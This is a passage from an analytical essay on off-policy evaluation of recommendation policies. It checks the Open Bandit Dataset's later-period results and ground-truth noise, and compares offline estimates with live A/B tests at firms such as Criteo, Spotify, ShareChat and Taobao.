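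In each of the other two campaigns, as in ALL, all 18 settings got worse with the Random log and 11 of 18 got better with the Thompson log. These counts depend on treating one figure in the men's results as a misprint. The paper gives a same-period error of 22.3% for Switch-DR at a threshold of 50, but with 34 items no weight can exceed 34, so this setting is identical to DR and should have the same error, 9.7%.

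With the Random log, IPW's error rose from 11.1% to 19.5% in the men's campaign and from 2.8% to 4.0% in the women's. Over all three campaigns and both directions, error rose in 75 of 108 comparisons (69%), a clear majority but not "almost all".

The workshop paper by Saito and colleagues goes further and lists as a key finding that the performance of all the estimators drops significantly on future data. Its results for the ALL campaign contradict this, because the direct method improved from 34.5% to 29.4%.

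*Open Dataset, Pipeline, and Benchmark for Off-Policy Evaluation*, a supplement on the same workshop's website, has different figures for the men's and women's campaigns. With the Random log, IPW's error in the women's campaign fell slightly on later data, from 3.3% to 2.8%, whereas it rose in the February 2021 version. Self-normalised IPW and DR also improved a little. With the Thompson log, the direct method and all three settings of Switch-DR improved in both campaigns, while IPW, self-normalised IPW and DR got worse.

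The supplement contains copying errors too. In the men's campaign, the same-period result for Switch-DR at a threshold of 10 is 0.19176 with a standard deviation of 0.05559, and both numbers are identical to DR's later-period result. Any single cell in these tables is therefore weak evidence. The division between estimators that improved and those that got worse is more trustworthy, because it recurs in separate campaigns.

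How much these errors would matter to ZOZOTOWN depends on the gap between the policies. In the ALL campaign, Thompson sampling led by 43%, so the firm would still make the right choice despite an error of 9.2%. In the men's campaign, the lead was 31%. If IPW's estimate from the first part of the week was 19.5% too low, the forecast lead would have been only about 6%, and a manager might have decided that the new policy wasn't worth adopting.

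### How a wrong estimate can move closer to the truth

In the ALL campaign with the Thompson log, the estimator settings that predicted clicks better in the later period than in the same period were mostly those that had been inaccurate to begin with. Every setting with a same-period error below 5.9% had a larger error in the later period, and every setting with a same-period error above 6.5% had a smaller one.

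The likely explanation starts with the reward model, which learned very little. According to the supplement, it gave a record with a click a higher predicted click rate than a record without one 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a stricter measure, relative cross-entropy, it improved on predicting the average click rate by less than 1%, and for the women's Random log it did slightly worse. The February 2021 version also scores the models on later data, but two of its logistic-regression entries are identical even though they are for different campaigns and opposite directions. At least one is probably a copying error, so those scores are a poor guide to how much accuracy fell.

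If a model predicts roughly the average click rate for every item, the direct method returns roughly the logging policy's click rate, whichever policy it is evaluating. The published figures fit this well. The next table compares the direct method's same-period error with the error from using the log's average click rate as the estimate. The ALL figures are from the February 2021 version and the others from the supplement.

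| Campaign | Log | Target | Error from repeating the log's click rate | DM's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | Random | Thompson | 30% | 23.4% |
| ALL | Thompson | Random | 43% | 34.5% |
| Men's | Random | Thompson | 24% | 24.2% |
| Men's | Thompson | Random | 31% | 24.3% |
| Women's | Random | Thompson | 25% | 22.9% |
| Women's | Thompson | Random | 33% | 31.9% |

This reveals the sign of the direct method's errors, which the relative error formula removes. Its estimates for Thompson sampling from the Random log must be too low, and its estimates for Random from the Thompson log must be too high.

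Suppose that visitors clicked a little more on everything in the last part of the week. With the Thompson log, the direct method's estimate for Random was about 0.471%, against a true rate of 0.35%, an error of 34.5%. If the true rate rises to 0.364%, the error falls to 29.4%, even though the estimate hasn't changed. The error of an unbiased estimate of 0.35% would rise from zero to about 4%.

With the Random log, the same rise would increase the direct method's error, because its estimate was already too low and the target would move further above it. So one small rise in click rates could explain why the direct method got better in one direction and worse in the other.

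The two directions also give similar estimates of the size of the rise. In the ALL campaign, the ratio of the direct method's estimate to the observed click rate fell from 1.345 to 1.294 (3.8%) with the Thompson log and from 0.766 to 0.743 (3.0%) with the Random log. If click rates changed by the same factor for every item, they were 3% to 4% higher in the later part of the week than in the earlier part. The men's and women's figures in the supplement also imply a rise, but the two directions differ more. The ratio fell by 10.4% with the Thompson log and 5.2% with the Random log for the men's campaign, and by 7.2% and 2.6% for the women's.

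This is an inference from the published averages, since the papers report neither signed errors nor daily click rates. Anyone with the dataset could check it by averaging the clicks for each day. A general rise of 3% to 4% in click rates roughly accounts for the increase in IPW's error from 5.1% to 9.2%, but not for the increase from 2.3% to 8.3% in the other direction. The rest may come from items whose click rates changed by different amounts, or from the smaller samples in the later-period test.

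If the inference is right, much of the shift in this experiment was of the kind that leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged.

### Why the best threshold changed

Switch-DR shows the same effect more gradually. As the threshold rises, its estimate moves from the direct method's towards DR's. With the Thompson log, the errors in the ALL campaign were as follows:

| Threshold τ | Same period | Later period |
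|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 500 | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| No threshold (DR) | 6.4% | 14.9% |

As the threshold rises, the error in both columns shrinks and then grows again, as it would if the estimate started too high, passed through the true value, and ended too low. In the same-period test, the estimate is closest to the true value at a threshold of 500. If the true value is higher in the later period, the estimate would match it at a lower threshold, about 100. On this reading, Switch-DR with a threshold of 100 predicted the later period well only because its estimate was a few per cent too high and the click rate rose by about that much.

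Saito and colleagues note that Switch-DR performs best in this direction "with a proper hyperparameter", and that its accuracy depends heavily on the value chosen. An analyst who tuned the threshold on the same-period test would have picked 500, and the error on later data would have been 6.6%. An analyst who tuned it on the later period would have picked 100, but doing so requires already knowing how the policy performed. If clicks fell in another week, a lower threshold could make the forecast worse.

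### What changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from August 2020, does not test prediction of a later period. It splits each policy's records at random, with 70% for estimation and 30% for the benchmark, so both parts cover the same week. It compares only IPW, DR and the direct method. It averages the estimates from 15 random splits and calculates one error from that average.

DR was the most accurate method in five of six comparisons, with errors between 0.7% and 8.4%. The introduction gives 8.5% as an upper limit on the errors of both IPW and DR, but IPW's errors in the men's campaign were 9.4% and 9.9%. The paper also describes the direct method as failing in all settings, although that method's error in predicting Random's click rate in the women's campaign was only 2.4%.

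Based on these results, the researchers used DR to search 12 new policies for the best one in each campaign. They estimated that these would raise the click rate by 56.7% to 64.5% over Thompson sampling, and described this as "valuable and reliable managerial input". However, they had used the random splits to test such estimates only within a single week.

The split by time appeared in the workshop paper at the end of 2020 and stayed in the February 2021 version. The main text of the October 2021 conference version emphasizes the choice of estimator instead and does not mention that the researchers had tested predictions of a later period.

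An appendix from the conference submission describes the tests that replaced the test of predicting a later period. They compare small logs of 10,000 records with large ones of 300,000, and logistic regression with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They use 200 bootstrap samples instead of 30 and report the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. The accompanying software can still split a log by time, and the appendix uses this option in an example that trains a policy on earlier records and evaluates it on later ones.

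These tests give good reason to worry about the choice of estimator. With the Thompson log in the ALL campaign, replacing logistic regression with gradient boosting cut DR's error by almost four fifths, from 0.00225 to 0.00048, when the true click rate was about 0.0035. In the women's campaign, with the Random log, the direct method had the lowest error of the seven methods, 0.00058 against at least 0.00152 for the rest. In the February 2021 version, the researchers had said that the direct method failed in every setting.

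In the same appendix, IPW's error in that women's test is 0.00165, about 26% of Thompson sampling's click rate of 0.64%. The February 2021 version reported an error of 2.8% for the same campaign, week and direction. The smaller log and the change of measure should only about double that error, to roughly 6%. The remaining gap of some 20 percentage points between the two same-period results is far larger than the increase from 2.8% to 4.0% that the earlier version reported when IPW was used to predict the later period.

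## What a later-period test can and cannot show

The Open Bandit paper attributes the larger errors on later data to a changing environment. But its later-period and same-period tests differ in more than their dates, and some of the other differences would raise the errors even if nothing at ZOZOTOWN had changed.

Both the estimate and the on-policy average that serves as ground truth come from only part of the week, so both are noisier. In a seven-day experiment with a single cut, the later period also covers only certain days of the week, so the test can't distinguish a weekend effect from a lasting trend.

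The bootstrap repeats don't show these problems. They resample only the log, according to Open Bandit Pipeline's software documentation, *Evaluation of OPE*, so the published standard deviations leave out the noise in the ground truth. All 30 repeats also start from the same log, so if that log gives an estimate that is 4% too high, the repeats will centre on that same estimate.

### How noisy is the ground truth?

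Saito and colleagues say in a footnote that small confidence intervals ensure an accurate ground truth. Those intervals are for the full week. The standard error of a click rate p from n records is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the Random policy in the ALL campaign, this is

√(0.0035 × 0.9965 / 1,374,327) ≈ 0.00005

or 0.005 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the published 95% margin of 0.010 points, which is 2.9% of the click rate of 0.35%. With half the data the margin grows by a factor of √2, to 4.0%.

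Recohut's *Evaluating Standard Off-Policy Estimators with Small Sample Open-Bandit Dataset* reproduces the default in the researchers' software. If the researchers used that default, the later period has 30% of the records and the margin is 5.2%. The table compares these margins with the rise in error between the two tests when IPW used the Thompson log to evaluate Random.

| Campaign | Margin, full week | Margin, half the data | Margin, 30% of the data | Rise in IPW's error |
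|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 2.9% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 5.9 points |
| Men's | 4.1% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 5.5 points |
| Women's | 2.9% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 5.3 points |

If the ground truth were off by its full margin of error, that could thus account for two thirds of the rise in error in the ALL campaign with a cut at the halfway point, and almost nine tenths with the software's default cut. An error that large is unlikely, though. The spread of the published errors suggests that chance variation in the log moves the IPW estimate by about 3.2% in the same-period test and 3.8% in the later one. When this variation is combined with the noise in the ground truth, the smaller samples would raise the reported error by only about one point on average.

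ZOZOTOWN ran the experiment once, so an unlucky result is still possible. With the default cut, the standard error of the gap between the estimate and the ground truth is √(3.8² + 2.6²) ≈ 4.6%. IPW's later-period error of 8.3% is 1.8 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 7% of the time. The same calculation gives about 7% for the men's campaign and 1% for the women's. Any one of these could be noise, but the campaigns have separate records, and it is unlikely that all three are. (The calculation treats records as independent. The site showed three items at once and visitors return, so the true noise is probably somewhat larger.)

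When the log came from Random, the ground truth was Thompson sampling's click rate, which has a margin of only 1.5% in the ALL campaign even on 30% of the data. Most of the noise is in the estimate, because the Random log is a ninth of the size. The results vary a lot. IPW's later-period error was 4.0% in the women's campaign, about what chance would produce if nothing had changed. In the men's campaign it was 19.5%, more than four standard errors, but the same-period error there was already 11.1%, so time can't be the only cause. *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024), which also uses this dataset, notes that an accurate ground truth needs many rounds and takes Thompson sampling, with its 12,357,200 rounds, as the evaluation policy.

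The noise also weakens the previous section's inference that click rates rose by 3% to 4% during the week. Both directions of the test pointed to a similar rise, but they are not independent. Random's early records supply the estimate in one direction, and its late records supply the ground truth in the other. If by chance the late records contain more than their share of the week's clicks, the early ones contain less, and both directions show a rise. With a cut at the halfway point, chance can move Random's second-half click rate away from its full-week rate by up to 2.9%. For Thompson sampling the figure is 0.8%, so its daily click rates could show whether the rise was real.

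### One estimate, two benchmarks

In a sounder test, the analyst estimates the new policy's value once, from the early part of the log, and compares that estimate with the policy's observed average reward on the same early days and on later days. Both averages should use the same number of records. The shift error doesn't depend on the estimator, so moving the benchmark to later dates changes the signed error of IPW, DR and the direct method by exactly the same amount, which is the change in the policy's observed average reward. The analyst can measure that change without an off-policy estimator.

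A later-period test can't show that one standard estimator is better than another at predicting the future. If the same estimates rank differently in a later-period test than in a same-period test, some of their existing errors have offset the change between periods, as the direct method's error probably did at ZOZOTOWN. Publishing signed errors would reveal these offsets. The test is more informative for estimators designed to forecast, because their estimates depend on the target date.

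### Several cuts and a placebo

An analyst can further improve the test by repeating it with different cuts. With seven days of data, they can estimate from each day and test on every later day, which gives 21 pairs. Six of these pairs are one day apart, but only one is six days apart. A single day of Random data in the ALL campaign has about 196,000 records and a margin of 7.6%, so most individual pairs would be too noisy to interpret. Each weekday also occurs only once, so separating a weekly cycle from a trend would take several weeks of data. Even then, the pairs overlap and shouldn't count as independent tests.

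A placebo test shows how large the errors would be if the two sets did not differ in date. The analyst shuffles all the records, splits them into an "early" and a "late" set of the same sizes as the real ones, and reruns the whole test, perhaps a thousand times. Each shuffled set contains every day of the week, so any rise in error comes from sample size and chance. If the error rises more under the real split than under 95% of the shuffled splits, the two periods probably differ.

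Shuffling individual records can make one unusual day look like a trend. For example, if a one-day sale fell after the cut, the real split could stand out from the shuffled ones for that reason alone. Shuffling whole days guards against this, but it needs more days than the Open Bandit Dataset has. There are only 21 ways to choose two "late" days out of seven, so even if the real split gives the largest rise of all, the chance of that happening at random is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

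### The logging policy as a yardstick

Most firms can't run the new policy in both periods, but the logging policy usually runs in both. The change in its average reward directly measures how much the environment changed for that policy. In the ALL campaign, the difference between the first and second halves of the week has a margin of error of about 1.6% for Thompson sampling and 5.7% for Random. A general rise of 3% to 4% would therefore be detectable in the Thompson sampling log but not in the Random log.

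If the logging policy's reward rose by 4% and the forecast for the new policy was 4% too low, the simplest explanation is a general rise in reward. But the logging policy's reward can stay nearly steady while the new policy's reward changes a lot. Suppose the logging policy showed banner B to only 1% of visitors. The fall in B's click rate would then lower the logging policy's reward by only 0.0012, compared with 0.108 for the new policy.

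### Errors in differences and rankings

The Open Bandit tests score each estimate by its distance from the policy's click rate. A firm that is choosing between two policies needs the error in the difference as well:

[V̂(π) − V̂(μ)] − [V_later(π) − V_later(μ)]

In the banner example, this error is zero for the holiday week and 0.048 for the week when visitors tired of B.

With many candidate policies, an analyst can also check whether the policies' estimated ranking matches their ranking in the later period, and how much reward the firm lost by picking the policy with the highest estimate instead of the one that performed best. The Open Bandit Dataset has only two policies, so each campaign provides only one pair of policies to rank.

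### Temporal drift matrices

Research on supervised learning, where a model predicts labels and no policy is involved, offers a pattern for testing at many distances in time. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, divide a dataset into periods, train a model on everything up to period i, and test it on every period j. They call the resulting grid a temporal drift matrix:

M_ij = performance on period j of a model trained through period i

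The diagonal cells are same-period tests, and the cells with j > i are later-period tests with different gaps. Subtracting the average of the later-period cells from the average of the diagonal cells gives a single "decay" score.

One of their datasets has 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to predict the student's sex. A large convolutional network, which is designed for images, was right about 93% of the time within its training period and 79% of the time on later years. A small network not designed for images fell from 69% to 62%. The better model lost about twice as much accuracy but was still well ahead on average. At the longest gaps between training and test years, all the models did little better than guessing. When the task was to sort scientific abstracts by subject, most models lost only about three percentage points. A test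 that split the data at a single date would have given only one point on one of these curves of accuracy over time.

Two features of the design would cause problems in off-policy evaluation. Because the training data are cumulative, a later cutoff means more training data as well as fewer later periods to test on. Holzinger and Colletti also score the diagonal cells on a held-out 30% of the period but the later cells on the whole period, so the cells differ in noise. Logs of a fixed length and benchmarks of equal size would avoid both problems.

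In the off-policy version, each cell would hold the signed error V̂ᵢ(π) − V_on,j(π), where V̂ᵢ uses the log from period i. This requires the new policy to have run in every period, for instance on a small permanent share of traffic. For a standard estimator, the grid can be calculated from its diagonal and the policy's average reward in each period. For a forecasting estimator, every cell to the right of the diagonal is a separate test.

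### What other benchmarks vary

Several larger benchmarks test OPE estimators far more thoroughly than a week of click data can, but they vary other things. Voloshin, Le and colleagues present the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS) for sequential problems in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They compare 33 methods in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro, and find that no method is consistently best. The experiments vary the number of steps (from 2 to 1,000), how rare rewards are, how random the environment is, how far apart the two policies are, and how well the models can represent the problem.

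COBS computes the ground truth by averaging 10,000 runs of the evaluation policy, and it repeats each experiment ten times. However accurate, these are same-period tests, because the simulator follows the same rules during those runs as it did when it produced the log. The "distribution mismatch" in the paper comes from the difference between the policies. DOPE, a related benchmark with ready-made datasets from simulated control tasks, varies the tasks and the policies, but its tests are also same-period.

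*Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Saito, Udagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduces IEOE, a procedure that repeats an evaluation with different tuning settings, evaluation policies and random seeds. It plots the whole distribution of squared errors instead of one average, so an analyst can avoid an estimator that is usually accurate but sometimes very wrong. This would have been useful for Switch-DR, whose error in the Open Bandit test depended heavily on its threshold. In this paper, "robustness" means robustness to the choice of settings, policies and seeds. The paper assumes that every record comes from the same distribution, so IEOE does not show how large an estimator's error could be in the worst month.

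Cross-validation has the same limitation, even though it uses a firm's own data. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) repeatedly split one log at random into two parts. They apply the estimator under test to one part and an unbiased estimator, such as IPW, to the other. Each estimator's score is the average squared difference between the two results plus a penalty for uncertainty, and the method picks the estimator with the lowest score. In experiments on nine classification datasets converted into bandit problems, the method was more accurate than earlier selection methods. The theory includes a term for how representative the log is, which they say is "out of our control". The term shrinks as the log grows, but only because they assume the log is a sample from the distribution of interest.

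In the banner example, cross-validation would favour the wrong estimator because it compares estimates only with the first week's log. IPW gives about 0.19 on both halves of that log, and the squared difference between the two estimates averages about 0.0001. An estimator that correctly forecasts 0.082 for the second week scores about 0.108², or 0.012, which is about a hundred times worse.

Splitting the log by date would partly solve this. The analyst would make the estimate from the early days and compare it with an IPW estimate from the later days. This later-period test doesn't require anyone to run the new policy. The IPW benchmark would be noisier than an on-policy average and useless for actions that the logging policy rarely takes, but most firms have such a log and few run a second policy alongside the first.

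### Limiting claims to what was tested

A later-period test with all these improvements still covers only the changes that happened to occur between its dates. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a vocabulary for stating which changes a test covered. They divide one step of interaction into five components:

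- the initial state, which in a contextual bandit corresponds to the mix of contexts;
- the observation mechanism, which determines what the system records about a given state;
- the policy implementation, meaning how the policy actually runs, for example at reduced numerical precision;
- the transition dynamics, which have no counterpart in a bandit;
- the reward mechanism.

Wibowo and colleagues define a shift by which components changed and whether they changed between training and use, during use, or both. Their definition excludes ordinary differences between the policy that collected the data and the policy learned from it, in line with the distinction between policy mismatch and environment shift.

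They argue that a claim of robustness should name the timing, components and changes tested, and should not extend beyond them. They support this with published benchmarks and with experiments on three learning algorithms in a small grid world, where the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed. None of the studies they selected had tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. Their work concerns learning agents, but the reasoning applies equally to estimators. An estimator that works well with a new mix of visitors may fail when the same visitors' tastes change.

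The rule is hard to apply to real logs because nobody knows which component changed. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The log records "left" 70% of the time in both periods, although both the camera and how often the agent starts on each side have changed. A site that monitors only the recorded mix of visitors could miss a change in the same way.

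They conclude that when the source of a change is unknown, a test can measure the response to that change but can't support claims about a particular kind of shift. By that standard, the Open Bandit result applies only to two policies on one fashion site over a few days, with an unknown mixture of changes.

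## Predictions compared with live results

A live A/B test records how a new policy performed. Comparing that result with an off-policy estimate provides evidence about forecasting if the estimate uses a log from the weeks before the A/B test, which makes the comparison a later-period test. A log from the A/B test's own control group gives a same-period test, which measures only estimation error. Most published comparisons use the control group's log or don't give the dates.

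Three older studies are the best known. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, by Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), examined product recommendations at the advertising company Criteo. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, by Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), examined playlist recommendations at Spotify. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, by Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko of the social media company ShareChat (2023), studied a feed of short videos.

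| Study | Live evidence | Best estimator | Agreement with live results | Dates of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilotte and colleagues | 39 A/B tests | Capped IPW, normalised for each context | Correlation of 0.49 | Same as the live test |
| Gruson and colleagues | 12 recommenders | Capped IPW, normalised overall | 54 of 66 pairs in the right order | Not stated |
| Jeunen and colleagues | 1 experiment | Reweighted discounted cumulative gain | Daily correlations of 0.17 to 0.91 for the new policy | Same as the live test |

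### Criteo: large errors without any gap in time

A Criteo banner shows a ranked list of several products, so there are a huge number of possible actions and some importance weights are very large. The usual remedy is to cap the weights, replacing any above a limit with the limit. In one test, the researchers needed a cap below 10² to keep the noise smaller than the 1% improvements they wanted to detect, but a cap above 10²³ to guarantee an equally small bias.

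With the chosen cap of 100, the correlation between the improvements estimated by capped IPW and the measured improvements was −0.15. Capping removes reward from the actions that the new policy chooses much more often than the old one, so the estimates were too low, and the method missed 64% of the real improvements.

Dividing by the sum of the capped weights raised the correlation to 0.24. But this can still reverse a decision, as an example in the paper demonstrates. Registered customers make up 10% of visitors and bring an average reward of 10 under the old policy and 12 under the new one. Everyone else brings 1 under both. The old policy is worth 1.9 and the new one 2.1. If capping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the normalised estimate for the new policy is

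(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8

and the firm rejects an improvement. Normalising separately for each context avoids this, and it gave the correlation of 0.49. This version missed 16% of the real improvements. When it predicted an improvement, the live test confirmed it 56% of the time.

Gilotte and colleagues consider missed improvements worse than false alarms, because a false alarm wastes one A/B test while a missed improvement never gets tested. Some of the disagreement must also come from noise in the live results, which would keep even a perfect estimator's correlation below 1. None of it comes from change over time, because the log and the test covered the same dates. A firm whose offline prediction fails should therefore consider estimator error before attributing the failure to change over time.

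### Spotify: a good ranking with the wrong sizes

Spotify ran 12 recommenders live in the summer of 2018, each on about 1% of users, and measured how often people who saw a playlist streamed from it. The offline estimates came from a production log of 1.34 million records. The paper doesn't say whether this log came before the live tests, so the comparison can't count as evidence about forecasting.

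With a cap of 100,000 and normalisation, the estimates ordered 54 of the 66 pairs of recommenders correctly (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.636) and placed the two best live performers in the top two. Without normalisation, they ordered 47 pairs correctly with a cap of one million and 44 with a cap of 100. A firm choosing a cap before its live test doesn't know which of these results it will get.

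The estimates were much less accurate about the size of the improvements. The recommender with the highest estimate was predicted to achieve 2.68 times the baseline's streaming rate, but it achieved 1.49 times. The recommender that did best in the live test had an estimate of 2.59 and a result of 1.56. Errors this large would matter little in choosing which candidates to test, but they would seriously distort a forecast of next quarter's listening.

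The cap of 100 without normalisation also produced narrow confidence intervals, with most pairs of recommenders significantly different. But the recommender it ranked highest came fourth from the bottom in the live test.

Gruson and colleagues had an easier problem than Criteo because they had only about 200 playlists to choose from, besides those a user had recently played. They treated this set as fixed, although they acknowledge that new playlists are added and old ones are removed.

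### ShareChat: following a change from day to day

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) scores a ranked list by adding up the items' rewards, with less credit for items further down, where fewer people look. Jeunen and colleagues show that a version of DCG is a form of IPW under certain assumptions, such as that one video's reward doesn't depend on the others in the feed. This version weights each reward by the chance that the user sees the item in its new position, divided by the chance of seeing it in its logged position.

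They computed this score for each day of a week-long experiment with over 40 million users and compared it with the live reward on the same day. For the new policy, the correlations were 0.91, 0.17, 0.49 and 0.88, one for each combination of two parts of the app and two kinds of reward. The published p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only five or six daily data points. A high correlation means that estimates from fresh logs can track changes in a policy's value. The method needs each day's log to estimate that day's value, so it doesn't predict the next day's.

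The offline scores also had the right sign in all 20 cases (five days times four reward signals) in which the live test had found a clear improvement. This is limited evidence, because all the cases come from one experiment and all are improvements, so a method that always favoured the new policy would also get 20 out of 20. Normalised DCG, a popular variant that divides by the best possible score, had the right sign in all 20 too, even though its daily correlations with live reward were all negative.

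### Recent work and a prediction across tests

Some recent industry work uses off-policy ideas within the live test, where no forecast is needed. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses the overlap between two policies to compare them more precisely from the same A/B test. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes a method called "counterfactual evaluation" that, despite its name, starts from live searches rather than a past log. Airbnb generates both rankers' results for each search and shows the user one of them.

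*Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (Guha and Pathak, 2025) comes closest to forecasting one test's result from another. Pathak works at the travel company Expedia. They had three A/B tests of rules for how much to pay in an auction. The first compared rule X with Y, the second X with Z, and the third Y with Z. They used X's log from the second test to estimate how Y would have done there, and compared this estimate with Z's observed result. The estimated differences between Y and Z had the same signs as the differences measured in the third test.

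This result is encouraging, but it is only one comparison. The paper gives no dates for the tests, and the researchers made the estimate after the third test had finished, using a model trained to imitate Y in place of Y itself. Both sides of the estimated comparison come from the second test, so a change between the tests that affected Y and Z equally would have cancelled out. A correct sign is therefore weak evidence that the estimated value of Y would have been right at another time.

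### Pricing at Taobao

*Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (October 2026), a study of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, includes both chronological tests and a live test. It starts from the premise that merchants adjust prices to demand. If they cut prices mainly when demand is weak, a model fitted to all periods at once may estimate that low prices reduce sales.

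The proposed method allows the level of sales to change but assumes that the shape of the response to price persists. Suppose an item sells 100 units at its usual price and 120 at a small discount, but 200 and 240 in a holiday week. The discount adds 40 units instead of 20, but the ratio is still 1.2. The method measures responses relative to a reference price, either as differences or as ratios (on a log scale), and picks whichever carries over better to a later validation period. It then ignores any remaining difference in the strength of the response. If the method has learned the shape correctly and the shape changes by at most ξ on the chosen scale, the price it picks falls short of the best one by at most 2ξ.

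The offline tests used records of 8.3 million items from December 1, 2025 to March 1, 2026. In each of six rounds, the researchers trained on 28 days, validated on the next 7 and tested on the 7 after that, then moved everything forward a week. They scored the resulting pricing rules with a doubly robust estimator, setting the merchants' own prices at 100:

| Pricing rule | Estimated value |
|---|---|
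| New method | 128.3 |
| Strong baseline from the business | 121.7 |
| Merchants' own prices | 100.0 |
| One model for all periods | 89.4 |
| The same kind of model, made time-aware | 73.0 |

Each rule in these tests comes from earlier data, but the estimate of its value uses sales from the test week. The tests can therefore show that a rule learned in January still suits February, but not whether an estimate made in January would have correctly predicted the rule's value in February.

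The live test ran from March 24 to April 18, 2026 on about 280,000 items. Compared with a control group, the value of goods sold rose by 1.16% (p = 0.037), the number of purchases by 1.70% and commission by 1.51%. The direction matches the offline results, and the test began more than three weeks after the offline data ended. The sizes of the effects are not comparable because the offline index compares the rules with merchants' logged prices rather than with the control group, and the study doesn't convert one measure into the other. The live system also retrained every week, so it was not a fixed policy with a value predicted in March.

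The paper uses public records of orange-juice sales at the Dominick's supermarket chain to look for early warnings that the assumption is failing. Across 78 weekly starting points, a worse fit on held-out data tended to be followed by a worse result the next week (rank correlation 0.37). The researchers treat this as a way to rank risks, not a guarantee for an unseen period.

### Hospital records from later years

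Treatment rules have similar evidence behind them, but they have not been tested live. Lee and colleagues tested their diuretic rule on records from a later year, which guards against a rule that suits only the earlier patients. But in those records, as in the multi-hospital data of Kalimouttou and colleagues, doctors made their own decisions rather than following a rule.

Neither study has outcomes from patients treated under its proposed rule, so neither can show whether its forecast of the rule's results was accurate. Agreement between years or hospitals is only partly reassuring. If doctors everywhere give a drug earlier to patients who look worse in ways the records don't capture, every dataset will have the same bias. A trial that randomly assigned some patients to the rule would show whether the forecast was accurate.

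### Simulators as a substitute

*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, the September 2026 proposal to screen policies with old A/B tests, checks its rankings in a simulator. The researchers ran each policy 100 times for 500 rounds each, using the same reward probabilities that had generated the logged data. In one setting, splitting visitors evenly between two treatments earned an average reward of 0.251 per round, while the adaptive policies earned 0.412 to 0.420, close to the best possible policy's 0.426. The offline estimates had correctly favoured the adaptive policies as a group.

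Nothing changes between the log and the simulation, so the paper calls this a best case and says its results do not establish robustness to covariate shift or temporal drift. For three public datasets, it reports only offline estimates.

Simulated users can also behave very differently from real ones. *UserArena* (2026) ran the same pair of ranking policies in several simulators and compared the effects with those in a production A/B test. The most accurate simulator recovered 71% of the live effect. Five others recovered between 0.4% and 30%, and two general-purpose language models overestimated the live effect.

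### Other reasons for a gap

An offline estimate made before the live test can be wrong even if the environment has not changed, because the live system may not have run the policy that the analyst evaluated. Suppose the new banner policy relies on a feature that is in the log but missing in production, so it falls back to showing each banner half the time. It will earn 0.15 instead of 0.19, although visitors behave as before. In February 2026, Pinterest's engineers described a case of missing features, though it involved prediction models rather than off-policy evaluation.

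A firm can use the live log to tell a deployment fault from a real shift. If the policy showed B on 50% of visits instead of the planned 90%, and B's click rate is still 0.20, the fault is in the deployment. If it showed B on 90% of visits and B's click rate fell to 0.08, visitors' responses have changed. The firm can make this check only if it records what the live policy did and the probabilities it used.

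Less obvious differences have the same effect. Business rules applied after the ranking model prevented the live feed from matching the model's output, so Jeunen and colleagues compared correlations instead of exact values. The adaptive policies in the September 2026 study keep learning once they are live, but the offline estimate treats each as fixed.

Logged data can also be misleading. Jeunen (2019), in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems*, points out that existing recommendations influence what users click, and that the logging probabilities needed to correct for this are often unknown. Another problem is that in a common test, the model predicts one randomly hidden item from each user's history. It can then use clicks made after that item, which a live system would not have.

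Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, compared offline evaluation with live results for five models on each of five services. They used recall, the share of hidden items that a model finds, rather than an off-policy estimator. Standard recall picked the best live model 12.86% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Using only earlier clicks and giving less credit for popular items raised this to 34.29%. These percentages are 9 and 24 successes out of 70, because each service was tested with 14 lengths of recommendation list, but they rest on only five separate sets of live results. The researchers also chose the best of 21 popularity settings after seeing those results, which probably overstates the improvement.

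## Estimating present value from recent data

Once an environment has changed, old records can make an estimate worse. An analyst can drop them or give them less weight, but the estimate then relies on less data and becomes noisier. How far back to look depends on how fast the policy's value is changing, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

### Sliding windows and exponential decay

Jagerman and colleagues, who showed how the bound on IPW's bias grows with the length of the log, propose two alternatives. Sliding-window IPW averages only the τ most recent weighted rewards:

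Window IPW = (1/τ) Σ wᵢ rᵢ, summed over the last τ interactions

Exponential-decay IPW keeps the whole log, but multiplies a record's weight by a factor α, slightly below 1, for every interaction that has happened since:

Decay IPW = [(1 − α)/(1 − αᵗ)] Σᵢ αᵗ⁻ⁱ wᵢ rᵢ

The fraction in front makes the decay factors add up to 1. At α = 0.9999, a record loses half its weight after about 6,900 interactions.

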